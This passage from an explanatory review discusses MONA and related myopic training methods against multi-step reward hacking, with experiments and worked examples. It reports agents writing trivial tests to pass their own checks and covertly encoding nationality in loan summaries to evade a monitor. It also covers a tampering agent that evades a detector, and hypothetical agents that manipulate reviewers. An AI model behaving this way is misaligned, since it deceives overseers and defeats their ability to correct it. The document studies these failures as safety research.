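Farquhar and colleagues analyse the two kinds of training with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In both diagrams, an arrow leads from the action aᵢ to the situation sᵢ, which here includes the action's immediate effects. Arrows lead from sᵢ to the reward for this step and to the next situation, sᵢ₊₁, which leads to its own reward and to the situation after that. In the diagram for ordinary training, every reward from step i onwards counts towards the agent's score when it chooses aᵢ, whereas in the diagram for MONA, only rᴵ and rᴬ for step i count.

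An agent has a *control incentive* over a variable if it could score higher by controlling it. Under a rule from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues, the diagram allows this incentive exactly when its arrows lead from the action, through the variable, to a reward that counts.

The theorem follows directly. For an ordinarily trained agent, the path aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → rᵢ₊₁ ends at a reward it is trained to maximize, and similar paths reach every later reward. The agent therefore has a control incentive over all situations and rewards from step i to step T. An agent trained with MONA has a control incentive only over sᵢ, rᴵ and rᴬ at the current step. Its actions today still affect what the manager will see and think next Monday, but it gets no reward for those effects.

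This leaves the path aᵢ → sᵢ → rᴬ, so the agent still has an incentive to make the reviewer think that the current step will turn out well, whether or not it will. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this. MONA would not stop the agent in the earlier example, where a lenient test won approval for 60% of proposals, because the agent chose the test and collected the approval within one step. It would not stop the small orders to the favoured supplier either. MONA mainly addresses an agent that gives something up now to make a later approval easier, including by spoiling evidence that the reviewer will need.

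The theorem also requires approval to depend only on the current step. If the manager waited to see how the week went before giving her approval, later events would affect this week's reward, and the agent would again have an incentive to influence them.

### An agent that writes its own tests

For experiments presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, Farquhar and colleagues built three tasks in which multi-step reward hacking was possible and easy to recognise. In the two tasks with language models, MONA and ordinary training used the same rewards, so any difference in results came from whether later rewards reinforced earlier steps.

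One of these tasks imitates a situation where developers depend on an agent to help evaluate its own work. The agent, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A fixed copy of the same model rated the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The code's score was the fraction of the agent's own tests that it passed. Farquhar and colleagues measured the code's real quality with separate tests that did not affect the reward.

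They trained on 649 problems, kept another 500 for evaluation, and ran each method with ten random seeds. The model was already good at such problems, so they told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They think this subtly affected what the model tried.

Both agents were writing better code after 300 to 400 training steps, although the ordinary agent's tests were already narrower. After about 500 steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote one trivial test and repeated it ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list and wrote code that returned its input unchanged, while the MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. The ordinary agent scored higher on its own tests and lower on the separate ones, even though both agents had tried easy tests during training.

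This is partly because the score for writing tests had only a tenth of the weight of the score for passing them. An ordinary agent could therefore lose 0.1 points by getting a rating of 0 for its tests and gain much more from the code. In MONA, the code's score doesn't reinforce the way the agent wrote the tests, so even a slight preference for better tests can determine which tests it learns to write.

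Whether the rater has such a preference is crucial. Filan asked why the MONA agent avoided trivial tests, since a trivial test can be correct. Lindner replied that the rater probably favoured thorough tests without being told to, and that the team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. He thinks the rater's preference makes the experiment more realistic, because a person would also find ten identical tests odd. That defence seems fair for tests that look so strange, but it is weaker for something like a missing renewal on a long purchasing list, which a busy manager might not find odd.

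### Loan decisions and a hidden signal

In the other language task, Gemini 1.5 Flash summarised an invented loan application, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. The data were deliberately biased so that the applicant's nationality, English or Welsh, always predicted the rewarded decision, while comparing income with expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. The agent was supposed to ignore nationality, and a second model penalised any reference to it in the summary. A decision earned 1 point if it matched the data and lost 1 point otherwise, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points per decision.

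With five seeds for each method, the ordinary agent scored above 0.4 while receiving almost no penalties for mentioning nationality. Farquhar and colleagues then changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, which showed that its decisions depended on nationality. It was passing on that information through the wording of its summaries, and the monitor missed it. The MONA agent scored close to 0.4, and the swap made little difference to its score.

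In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty and rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still signalled it covertly, so the monitor was not the reason for the hidden signal. The researchers suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training, and that this tendency shaped what it learned. If so, a developer can't avoid hidden signals just by leaving the monitor out of training.

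The researchers also checked whether the agent's two steps depended on each other by having an untrained copy of the model make the decision from the agent's summaries. Early in training, the ordinary agent had little advantage over the copy. Its summaries influenced even a reader that hadn't learned to interpret them, much as a slanted report might influence a manager. Later the agent's advantage rose to about 50%, similar to the MONA agent's. The ordinary agent's second step had become better at reading the first step's signal, while the MONA agent had learned to make good decisions from neutral summaries.

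MONA doesn't remove every incentive to use nationality in this task. If a summary accidentally included a clue to nationality, an agent that noticed it in the second step would earn more reward in that step. Lindner told Filan that the training was probably too weak, or the model too poor at spotting such clues, for this to happen. He was unsure whether stronger training would change the result.

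### The camera and the boxes

To study longer plans, Farquhar and colleagues used a *gridworld*, a simple simulation in which an agent moves between squares, in this case on a four-by-four board. The agent should push one of two boxes into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. But the agent gets 1 point for every box, so it can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. It loses 0.01 points for every move and has at most 50 moves. If the intended solution took 5 moves, the agent would earn 0.95 points, and if the hack took 15, it would earn 1.85.

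A program gave the approval in this task. Farquhar and colleagues first found a policy that pushed in one box as intended, then set the approval for reaching each position to the average reward this policy would earn from there. Blocking the camera brings that policy no closer to finishing, so the agent gets no extra approval for it. The researchers added random errors to these values to imitate an imperfect reviewer.

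They then varied the optimization horizon from 1 step, which is MONA, to the full 50. With accurate approval, the agent did the task properly at a horizon of 1 and learned to block the camera at longer horizons. According to Lindner, the hack appeared first from starting positions where it took the fewest moves. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, which narrowed the range of horizons that gave good results. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon produced good performance without the hack. Lindner said he had expected noise to do more damage.

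Random errors are probably the easiest kind to handle, because they rarely favour the same bad plan repeatedly. Lindner called them fairly benign and said that consistent errors could be worse, particularly if a reviewer kept rewarding steps that happened to prepare a hack. It is not yet known whether real reviewers do this. Even so, when Farquhar and colleagues removed approval altogether, the agent hacked less than one with very noisy approval, although it needed a longer horizon to finish the task.

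The results so far came from an exact calculation for every position on the board. MONA also worked with a neural network trained by a standard method, over ten runs each for MONA and ordinary training. A further test started from a network that always blocked the camera. MONA trained it out of this habit in about as many steps as a new network needed to learn the task. MONA also affects which strategies an agent happens to try, so it could prevent a hack just by making the agent less likely to find it. This network was already using the hack, so the improvement must have come from the changed rewards. For this test, Farquhar and colleagues plotted the best of three runs and reported that the others were similar.

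The team also described an experiment that didn't work. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the team expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating but never settled on one. They ended up bidding as they did under MONA, so the experiment couldn't test whether MONA prevents this kind of coordination.

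### How far ahead, and how long a step

*M-step myopia* covers the range between MONA and ordinary training. It counts the rewards for M steps and uses approval for what comes after them. In the gridworld, M = 1 is MONA and M = 50 is ordinary training. Lowering the discount factor γ instead reduces the weight of later rewards gradually. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away still has about 35% of its full weight. With M-step myopia, rewards within the M steps can count in full, and later ones don't count directly.

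Rewards beyond the M steps that training counts can still influence the agent indirectly when M is more than 1. Suppose M is 2, so that training judges the purchasing agent's first week by its rewards in the first two weeks. The agent's behavior in the second week depends on training that also counts the third week's rewards. Those rewards can therefore affect what the agent does in the second week, which in turn affects how training judges the first. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be less dangerous than openly optimizing for the distant future, but they find its effects hard to predict.

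A longer horizon doesn't always produce a higher total reward, either. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which an agent choosing between two paths does worse when it looks slightly further ahead. The rewards below follow Lindner's description of the example.

| Path | Reward at each step | Total after one step | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1, −10, 100 | 1 | −9 | 91 |
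| Lower | −1, 10, −100 | −1 | 9 | −91 |

An agent that looks one step ahead takes the upper path and gets 91 by luck, while one that looks two steps ahead takes the lower path and gets −91. Similar luck can lead an agent into a long reward hack if the opening moves happen to score well on their own, so Farquhar and colleagues couldn't prove that a short horizon rules out hacks of a certain length. They consider stumbling on a hack much less dangerous than searching for one, which seems reasonable if harmful plans that look good are rare.

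In another version of the gridworld, the agent had to use one, two or three semi-transparent boxes to block the camera. The more boxes the hack needed, the longer the horizon could safely be. But developers won't know in advance how many steps the shortest serious hack would take, so they have to guess cautiously.

The length of a step raises the same problem. If the manager switched from weekly to monthly reviews, the agent could let the contract lapse in the first week and place the emergency order in the third, all within one step. MONA would then reinforce both actions with the same reward, and the multi-step hack would become a single-step one. To prevent it, the manager would have to notice the connection between the two actions in one long proposal. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise keeping each step small enough for reviewers to evaluate accurately, and well below the size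 the agent would need to do something unacceptable.

Lindner similarly advises choosing the longest step in which the agent couldn't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't undo, since longer steps give it more room to find good strategies. For a research agent, this might mean judging its approach after an hour instead of its results after a day. For a very capable agent, even an hour may be too long. But very short steps bring back the problems of tired reviewers and accumulating harm.

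### Approval that a program has to learn

The gridworld's approval came from a policy that already had the right answer, which real reviewers rarely have. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced that policy's approval with approval learned from examples. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, who used AI tools for some of the coding, experiments and writing.

Heath began with data that MONA's designers had released from their neural-network runs. By the end of training, the ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never hacked and did the task as intended in 99.9% of cases. These figures confirm what the original data show, but they don't come from a new training run.

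For the new experiments, Heath trained one classifier to predict whether a move would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to a hack. The approval was the difference between their predictions. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time and failed the rest of the time.

This result provides little evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that can hardly push a box into a hole has little ability to hack, a point Heath also makes. The agents trained for between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. With longer training, they might have become competent or started to hack. The second classifier also needed examples labelled as hacks, whereas MONA is meant for situations where nobody can recognise hacks.

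Heath's software includes approval with random errors and approval that is deliberately wrong in a consistent way. The paper gives no separate results for either, only a general statement that strong reward hacking didn't return in the short runs, so it doesn't answer Lindner's question about consistent errors.

Evidence from more realistic language-model agents is also thin. Lindner told Filan in 2025 that the team had hoped to test MONA in much more complex settings, but the models of the time didn't try sensible enough strategies for the training to work. He expected that such tests had since become much easier. In March 2026, Heath still listed language models among the settings for future work.

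### What MONA costs and what it cannot promise

An agent trained with MONA will usually earn less measured reward than one trained in the ordinary way, because MONA doesn't maximise total reward. This was good in the coding task, where the measured reward was misleading. When the measure is accurate, though, earning less reward means the agent does the task less well.

Farquhar and colleagues prove two results about how large the loss has to be. Suppose the approval for a step equals the reward an expert could expect to earn by taking over afterwards. If training works perfectly, the MONA agent will do at least as well as the expert, because it chooses the best next step instead of copying the expert's. If the approval instead equals the highest reward anyone could expect to earn afterwards, MONA finds the best policy for the original reward.

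The second result offers limited reassurance, because if the original reward has a flaw, its best policy may be a reward hack, and perfect approval of this kind would teach the agent to carry it out. Filan points out that MONA would then amount to ordinary reinforcement learning. The method protects people partly because reviewers fail to see how some plans would succeed, so it will also miss good plans that they fail to recognize.

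Farquhar and colleagues give AlphaGo's 37th move as an example of a good plan that MONA would probably miss. Filan, who follows computer Go, is less sure. Lee Sedol and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, so he thinks a top player might have rated it fairly highly. He suggests training a Go program with approval from a much weaker program and seeing how far it surpasses its reviewer. Lindner liked the idea, but neither reported a result. Lindner is optimistic about research agents for a related reason. He often recognises a good research proposal that he would not have thought of himself.

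In their 2025 paper, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to monitor agents for reward hacking first, and to consider MONA where even rare, well-disguised failures would be unacceptable. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time. They were concerned that ordinary training against an imperfect monitor might teach an agent to avoid detection rather than to behave well. They compared this to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

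MONA also doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the coding task, the agents sometimes wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. A penalty for long code removed the incentive to do this, but that fix was separate from MONA and targeted a hack that people had noticed. Farquhar and colleagues argue that hacks within one step are usually easier to find and less harmful, because the agent has fewer options and less time. Their argument depends on keeping steps small, and it offers little reassurance if one misleading report is enough to win approval for something irreversible.

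Finally, MONA isn't guaranteed to prevent multi-step hacks. Each step of a harmful plan might look best to the reviewer at the time, and MONA would then reinforce all of them. An agent might also learn goals that differ from its reward, then take a single action that commits its later selves to those goals. Training wouldn't reward it for doing this, but Farquhar and colleagues accept that agents that do well in training might also be the sort that would choose to do it.

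## How the reviewer should judge a step: forecasts or outcomes

MONA needs a reviewer who looks ahead. A purchasing manager who ignored the future would have no reason to prefer a list that renews the second supplier's contract, because this week the renewal only costs money. But some ways of looking ahead reward the agent for the plans that MONA is meant to discourage.

In the earlier example, renewing beat lapsing by 8 to 6 under MONA, because the manager's 3 points of approval outweighed the fee. Suppose that instead of judging the lists herself, she sets her approval equal to an accurate forecast of next week's reward, which is 6 points after a renewal and 10 after a lapse. Lapsing then wins by 16 to 11, even though training still ignores everything after the current step. If she blends the forecast with her own judgment, lapsing wins once the forecast makes up more than two-sevenths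 of her approval.

### Six ways to look ahead

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce an approval and rank them roughly from safest to least safe. They expect that the more an approval depends on the outcome the agent would achieve, the higher the measured reward will be, and the greater the risk that some of it comes from reward hacking.

| How the reviewer judges a step | What earns approval | How a multi-step hack could still pay |
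|---|---|---|
| She forecasts how she would finish the task herself | Steps that would help her | She misjudges what would help |
| She estimates the step's value if the agent continues | Steps whose use she can see | She foresees a good result but not the bad means |
| She asks a more powerful predictor | Steps the predictor expects to score well | The predictor foresees the hack and counts it as success |
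| She finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality | Steps after which she scores well | The step nudges her into completing the hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Steps after which it scores well there | The hack works in the simulator |
| She waits for the real outcome | Whatever ordinary training would reward | The hack works |

A manager who judges a step by predicting how she would continue the work herself asks how she would run purchasing from next Monday if this list went out today. She would want two suppliers to choose from, so she marks the lapse down. This method restricts the agent most, because she approves only plans that she could complete herself. Farquhar and colleagues expect that she will often do better to estimate how useful the step would be if the agent continued the work, since people can evaluate plans that they couldn't make or carry out. Their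 main experiments used this second kind of approval.

A more powerful predictor could be a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen and the prices serve as forecasts. Traders bet on what they expect, even if they disapprove of it. In the loan task, a trader who noticed that a summary secretly conveyed nationality would expect a high score and bet on it, and the reviewer would see only the price. *MONA three month later*, a 2025 update by MONA's designers, says that the reviewer isn't allowed to use a highly accurate simulator or market to predict the future and then rate the result. It says the future should influence training only through paths that a trusted person can imagine and would approve of. The original MONA paper is more permissive and includes prediction markets among the methods a developer could use.

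A manager who finishes the task herself may complete a hack without realising it. Once the contract has lapsed, she too would place the emergency order with the favoured supplier, because the factory needs parts. If success means parts delivered on time, both her order and the lapse that led to it score well.

If the agent finishes the task in a perfect simulator, its incentives are much the same as in ordinary training. An imperfect simulator gives a little protection, because the agent gains nothing from exploiting features of the real world that the simulator leaves out.

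The ranking is based mostly on argument. Farquhar and colleagues left it to others to test the whole range in a realistic setting. Heath began this testing with approval learned from examples, but the agents completed the task so rarely that the results can't show where hacking returns in the ranking.

### When a frozen model finished the task

Farquhar and colleagues tested one outcome-based method on the loan task. A frozen model read the agent's summary and made the loan decision, and the score for that decision became the approval for the summary. Because training did not change the frozen model, the agent couldn't develop a private code with it.

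The hack still returned, as the agent quickly learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, which swayed the frozen model's decisions. Changing only the applicant's nationality changed the decisions, which had not happened when a language model rated the summaries without seeing any loan decision.

Such changes in tone can be slight. Farquhar and colleagues show two summaries for a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, leaving a margin of $355. When the applicant was Welsh, so that acceptance earned the reward, the summary described a very low debt-to-income ratio. When she was English, it warned that she had very little disposable income. Neither summary mentioned her nationality.

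The task had only two steps, so the result is only weak evidence of how strong the effect would be in longer work. The comparison is still informative because training was myopic in both versions and only the source of the approval differed. It also suggests that replacing the real manager with a fixed simulation of her would be poor protection, since an agent can learn how any fixed reader reacts.

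One advantage of showing reviewers the consequences is that it helps against deception within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Liang and colleagues to show people the simulated outcome of an AI system's action before they rate it, which would expose flattering but useless advice. For future systems with superhuman abilities, however, Farquhar and colleagues think it safer to judge by forecast and use other methods against single-step deception.

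### Waiting to see what happened

Some steps are very hard to judge in advance. When a purchasing agent emails a supplier, the manager may not know whether the email was good until the supplier replies. Ordinary training avoids this problem by reinforcing the email if it later leads to a good deal.

In a compromise called *semi-myopia*, the reviewer waits until the whole run has finished and rates each step knowing the results. Each rating still reinforces only its own step. Semi-myopia makes reviewing easier, but it restores the incentive for long manipulative plans. Suppose ten weeks of the agent's steps have convinced the manager that depending on one supplier is a triumph. She rates all ten steps highly for contributing to it, and training reinforces all ten, just as one high reward at the end would in ordinary training.

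Showing the reviewer only the immediate result of a step is much less risky. If an agent is booking a restaurant table, for example, she could see which page a click opens before she rates the click. This adds little danger, because MONA already leaves the agent with an incentive to control the immediate result, and it prevents some silly mistakes. Even if she can't see the result before rating, a mistaken approval needn't ruin the task. If she carelessly approves a click on the menu, she can see at the next step that the agent is on the wrong page and approve going back. The agent wastes some time but still books the table.

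Outcomes can also influence approval through the reviewer's own experience. People who make forecasts usually check the results and adjust. If the manager notices that the figures look good in the weeks after a contract lapses, she may rate the next such list higher. In the earlier example, her approval for the lapse would only have to rise from 0 to just over 2 for training to favour it. An AI reviewer that developers kept retraining on outcomes could end up approving whatever earned the most reward. A reviewer who never learned from results would avoid this problem but would keep making the same mistakes.

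### The novelist

An agent may be able to manipulate even a reviewer who never sees an outcome, because she has to imagine one. Filan put this objection to Lindner, crediting it to a 2020 post by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Suppose an agent has to write a bestselling novel and may submit only one paragraph at a time, which is too little to sway anyone. It plans a novel full of propaganda for AI and submits a harmless opening paragraph. To judge that paragraph, the reviewer has to imagine the rest of the book. If she imagines it in enough detail, she in effect reads the propaganda, warms to it and rates the paragraph more highly. Training then reinforces the planning behind the paragraph.

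The reviewer could try to foresee only that there will be propaganda, without imagining what it says. But the propaganda might help the book sell, so she can't judge the book's prospects without working out how the propaganda would affect readers. She could instead keep her forecast too vague for the propaganda to work on her, but then she couldn't reward any plan that depends on details. Someone supervising the construction of a rocket, for example, has to see why a particular bolt matters months before it goes in. Engineering requires more precision than persuasion does, so a forecast precise enough for the rocket would probably be precise enough to reproduce the propaganda.

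This dilemma is probably less severe than it sounds, because foreseeing that a book would persuade people is different from being persuaded by it. Lindner made a similar point about a drug that makes people approve of things. Someone who watched a simulation of herself taking the drug and then approving would be more suspicious than someone who had already taken it. Many useful steps also don't need a detailed forecast. The manager can see the value of a second supplier without knowing which orders it will fill. But this helps more with routine work than with the novel plans that make a very capable agent worth having.

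Lindner agreed that a manipulative policy could be the best one under MONA, but he thought training was unlikely to find it, because the story starts with an agent that is already planning to manipulate. Filan replied with an admittedly unrealistic example in which no such plan is necessary. An agent that makes chemicals happens to produce a slightly intoxicating one. The reviewer foresees that it will make her feel good and that she will then approve, so she approves now. Slightly stronger versions earn slightly more approval, and training moves the agent towards them. Lindner had no argument against this case. He thought the problem was that the outcome had influenced the approval.

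Filan then pointed out that the danger depends on how much the reviewer foresees. If she doesn't foresee that a strange step will pay off, she gives it no credit. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that earns money through ransomware and could get past a security scanner by compressing its malicious code. A reviewer who has never thought about compression has no reason to prefer the compressed version, so training with MONA would not teach the agent to do this. If she foresees both the payoff and how it would come about, she rejects the step. The danger arises when she correctly expects a good result but doesn't foresee the bad means of getting it.

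Lindner thought this combination was unlikely, although he agreed that it could arise with a prediction market. Filan suggested that it could also arise when an agent delegates a job to a company, person or program that will pursue a clear target. Such delegation seems fairly common, so the combination may be less rare than Lindner expects. For example, a manager who pays a consultancy a share of any savings can be confident of savings without knowing how the consultancy will find them.

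### Whether small mistakes stay small

Supporters of judging by forecast argue that the forecasts needn't be perfect, because small mistakes in approval do less damage than small mistakes in an ordinary reward. If an agent earns a point for every berry it collects, gaining power will help it collect more, but a person approving each step would refuse if the agent tried to take over the world to get berries. In a well-known experiment, an agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points, which a person judging each move would not have approved.

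Critics reply that a person who noticed the circling could also have withheld an ordinary reward. If the reviewer approves steps because she expects them to produce more berries, she will also approve some that gain power, unless she notices the harm. Supporters think people are better at judging actions than at assigning rewards. That is plausible for familiar tasks, where the reviewer knows roughly what good work looks like, but less plausible for strategies nobody has tried.

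Another defence is that many separate judgments would have to fit together to produce a dangerous policy. Suppose that a harmful plan needs ten approvals, and the manager has a 10% chance of wrongly granting each one. If her errors are independent, the chance that all ten steps get through is one in ten billion. But if she judges every step by the same forecast, one error in it could affect all ten, and the chance could be close to 10%. The novelist's reviewer has this problem because she imagines the same book each time she judges a paragraph.

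That weakens the defence but does not defeat it, because a chain of mistaken approvals could lead an agent to manipulate its reviewer without seeking power. Critics answer that a reviewer who wants a capable agent will reward steps towards valuable outcomes, and that power helps achieve most such outcomes. The two sides have not settled how often a reviewer would approve steps that gain power without recognising them as dangerous.

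The defence is more convincing for steps whose only purpose is to build a means of fooling the reviewer. MONA gives the agent no credit for fooling her later, and she has no reason to like the step now. But this protection disappears if her approval matches the value an ordinarily trained agent would place on the step, because that value includes the benefit of fooling her. So the training's safety depends less on whether it is called "myopic" than on whether an error in one judgment can spread to the others.

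Training an agent by imitation avoids judging consequences. Each step is scored by how closely it matches what the reviewer would have done, so manipulation doesn't raise a step's score unless she would have taken that step herself. To do better than an unaided person, the agent would have to imitate someone with a lot of help, for example from AI assistants. Critics accept that imitation avoids the novelist problem in theory, but they doubt that such agents could compete with others. It is also unclear whether an agent trained to imitate someone pursuing a goal would only imitate that person or would start to pursue the goal too.

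Much of this disagreement is about whether people can judge a step without estimating its consequences. They often seem to, as when most people, without first adding up the results, reject killing one person to give organs to five others. The manager could similarly refuse to go below two suppliers, whatever she expects to happen. But she can't use a rule like that to tell which of an agent's unfamiliar plans are good. If the agent understands purchasing much better than she does, she will probably have to forecast results instead. Supporters therefore hope to give reviewers AI help that keeps them ahead of agents.

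### Good steps that nobody can recognise

The drawback of judging by forecast is that the agent doesn't learn good steps whose value the reviewer can't see. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Byrnes gives the example of an AI system designing an aeroplane that proposes emailing the bolt supplier to ask what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This might be an excellent question, but the reviewer hasn't done the design work and may need to know a lot about the project, aerospace engineering and metallurgy to see why it matters.

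The reviewer has to rate the useful question above all the others that merely look useful, not just find it reasonable, because the system chooses proposals only by her rating. Suppose there are 1,000 similar proposals, of which only one would advance the project, and she wrongly rates 1% of the useless ones as highly as the useful one. The system then has about eleven equally rated proposals to choose from, ten of which lead nowhere. To do better, she might have to redo much of the project herself.

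Byrnes expects particular trouble with steps that gather information. Suppose a system designing a laser sensor for cars says it is unsure about a safety limit and asks to buy the official standard for $225. The auditor can't check whether the system is unsure, only whether she would be in its place. Training therefore favours questions that look as if they would resolve the system's confusion, whether or not they do.

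He also cites AlphaGo's 37th move as something a system would not learn this way. The loss seems to depend partly on how far the reviewer can look ahead. According to Filan, some opening moves by Go programs look bad to people until they play out about ten more moves and find that their best replies don't work. A reviewer who could look that far ahead might learn to approve such moves, even though a typical game lasts about 200 moves. Lindner suggested having a team of experts debate each move. Either approach would make every approval take more work.

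Byrnes thinks that training this way could weaken very advanced systems so much that they would achieve nothing significant. He allows that it may not weaken present systems and may even improve them, and his argument again assumes AI that learns differently from today's language models. In the coding experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the MONA agent improved on the separate tests although its rater was a copy of the same model, so a reviewer doesn't always have to be more capable than the agent. However, the agent also earned rewards for code that passed its tests and, unlike the rater, had instructions to program badly.

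An agent could reduce this drawback by explaining why its step is useful. The auditor might understand the bolt question after reading a page about metallurgy. Farquhar and colleagues allow such explanations but warn that they can make single-step reward hacking more likely. Byrnes expects the explanations to gradually become more elaborate and turn into subtle manipulation, and even into false statements where the auditor cannot check them.

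## Objectives that give the agent no reason to influence the reviewer

Under MONA, an agent still has a reason to make its explanations persuasive, whether or not they are accurate. Other designs change what the agent optimizes so that it gains nothing by swaying the reviewer, even within the current step.

### Feedback on a step the agent does not take

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the agent's policy picks two actions independently in each situation. The agent carries out one, and the reviewer rates the other, called the *query*. Training then makes the query more or less likely according to its rating. As in MONA, training is myopic and relies on the reviewer to take long-term effects into account.

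Suppose the purchasing agent can send a plain list, which deserves 6 points, or a list with a gift for the manager, which deserves 2. The gift puts her in such a good mood that she adds 10 points to anything she rates that week. If she rates the list the agent sent, the list with the gift gets 12 points and the plain list gets 6. Suppose instead that she rates an independent query, and the agent sends the gift with probability *p*. A plain query then gets 6 + 10*p* on average and a gift query gets 2 + 10*p*. The plain query scores 4 points higher whatever *p* is, because sending the gift raises both ratings equally.

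The general proof is short. Let δ(k) be the honest rating of query k, c the bonus from tampering, and g(k) the change to the policy that makes k more likely. Training moves the policy, on average, by

E[(δ(k) + c) g(k)] = E[δ(k) g(k)] + E[c] E[g(k)].

The bonus can be averaged separately from g(k) because it depends on the action the agent took, which the policy picked independently of k. The average of g(k) is zero because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1, so the term with the bonus is also zero.

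Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The world stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push or throw. They counted an episode as tampering if the stored value ever differed from the true value by more than 10.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78% | 1.0 |
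| Ordinary, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Myopic approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the blocks couldn't affect | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came with myopic approval. The agent trained with it tampered only when it happened to come across the blocks. With a second learning algorithm, decoupling lowered tampering from 26% to 12%. These are early results from two training runs per method, and the approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, not from people.

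The detector had stopped a different tampering agent in 98% of episodes, but the agent that trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The proof assumes that tampering raises every rating equally. This assumption fails for what Uesato and colleagues call *self-aggrandizing actions*, which raise the ratings of queries about those same actions. Suppose that instead of a gift, the agent sends a glowing report with any list that favours one supplier, and the report adds 10 points only to the ratings of such lists. If the agent chooses these lists with probability *p*, their average rating is 2 + 10*p*, against 6 for a plain list. Training therefore favours them once the agent already chooses them more than 40% of the time, and pushes towards the plain list below that. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their guarantee could survive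 if such actions were rare enough, but they did not prove it.

Written proposals create a further difficulty because they can persuade the manager as soon as she reads them, even if the agent never carries them out. Describing how to push a block, by contrast, doesn't move it. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that training on human feedback can make language models more persuasive and lead evaluators to accept more wrong answers. Decoupling therefore closes only part of the evidence route. Myopic training deals with setting up later approvals, but neither method stops the small orders to the favoured supplier.

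### Leaving out effects that run through the reviewer

A more general approach is to decide which effects of an action may count toward the agent's objective. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what state it should be in and deliberately changing it can easily do harm. A manager's opinion of her suppliers fits this description.

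The purchasing agent's weekly report can earn reward by changing the manager's opinion, which changes what she approves next Monday, and the approved orders earn reward. The orders themselves earn reward by a different path, by filling the warehouse with stock that keeps the factories running. A *path-specific objective* counts the second path but not the first. The designer calculates it as the reward the agent's action would bring if the manager held the opinion she would have held after some default action.

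Suppose a slanted report takes extra work, which lowers this week's reward by 1 point, but wins the manager over and raises next week's reward from 6 to 10. The default is a plain report.

| Report | This week | Next week, as it happens | Next week, with her default opinion | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8 | 6 | 6 | 14 | 14 |
| Slanted | 7 | 10 | 6 | 17 | 13 |

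The hard part is choosing the "natural" value of her opinion. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest freezing it at its present value, using a rule for how it tends to change, or simulating how it would develop if a trustworthy policy were in charge. Freezing works badly if she ought to change her mind, for example because a supplier has doubled its prices. They consider simulation the most principled option, but someone must decide what a trustworthy agent would have reported. Doing that reliably already requires knowing a good deal about which reports are manipulative.

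An experiment can't settle the matter either, because it would need a manager who had read the plain report in a company experiencing every other consequence of the slanted one. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt note that experiments can't identify these effects beyond a single time step without further assumptions, although a simulation can calculate them.

The problem may be easier when the reviewer is an AI system, because a developer can run a second copy that has not seen the report. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) uses a similar comparison to train language models, rewarding a model for keeping its answer close to the one it gives when the user applies no pressure. The reference answer changes with the background material, so the model can't score well by ignoring evidence. This shows one way to obtain a natural value, but it doesn't test whether an agent will leave its reviewer alone,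 because the model being trained is the one under influence.

Leaving a path out of the objective also excludes its good effects. If the agent warns the manager that a supplier is about to go bankrupt, the warning helps only by changing her mind. The agent would get no reward for it unless the developer rewarded accurate reporting separately.

The designer also has to choose the right thing to leave out of the reward calculation. Letting a contract lapse makes it expensive for the manager to refuse, without changing her opinion of anyone. To prevent this, the designer would have to treat her approval itself as delicate and calculate next week's reward from what she would have approved with the contract in place. The agent would still be rewarded for the small orders, because that reward comes through deliveries.

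### An agent that assumes it can't affect anyone

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (Hubinger and Shimi, 2021) proposes a similar cut in the agent's reasoning. An agent using LCDT ("lonely causal decision theory") works out what its actions would cause. Before choosing, it removes the last link in every causal chain from its action to another agent's decision or to one of its own later decisions, and puts a fixed expectation in its place. A purchasing agent using LCDT would see no advantage in letting the contract lapse to win over the manager, because it would assume that her next decision would be the same either way.

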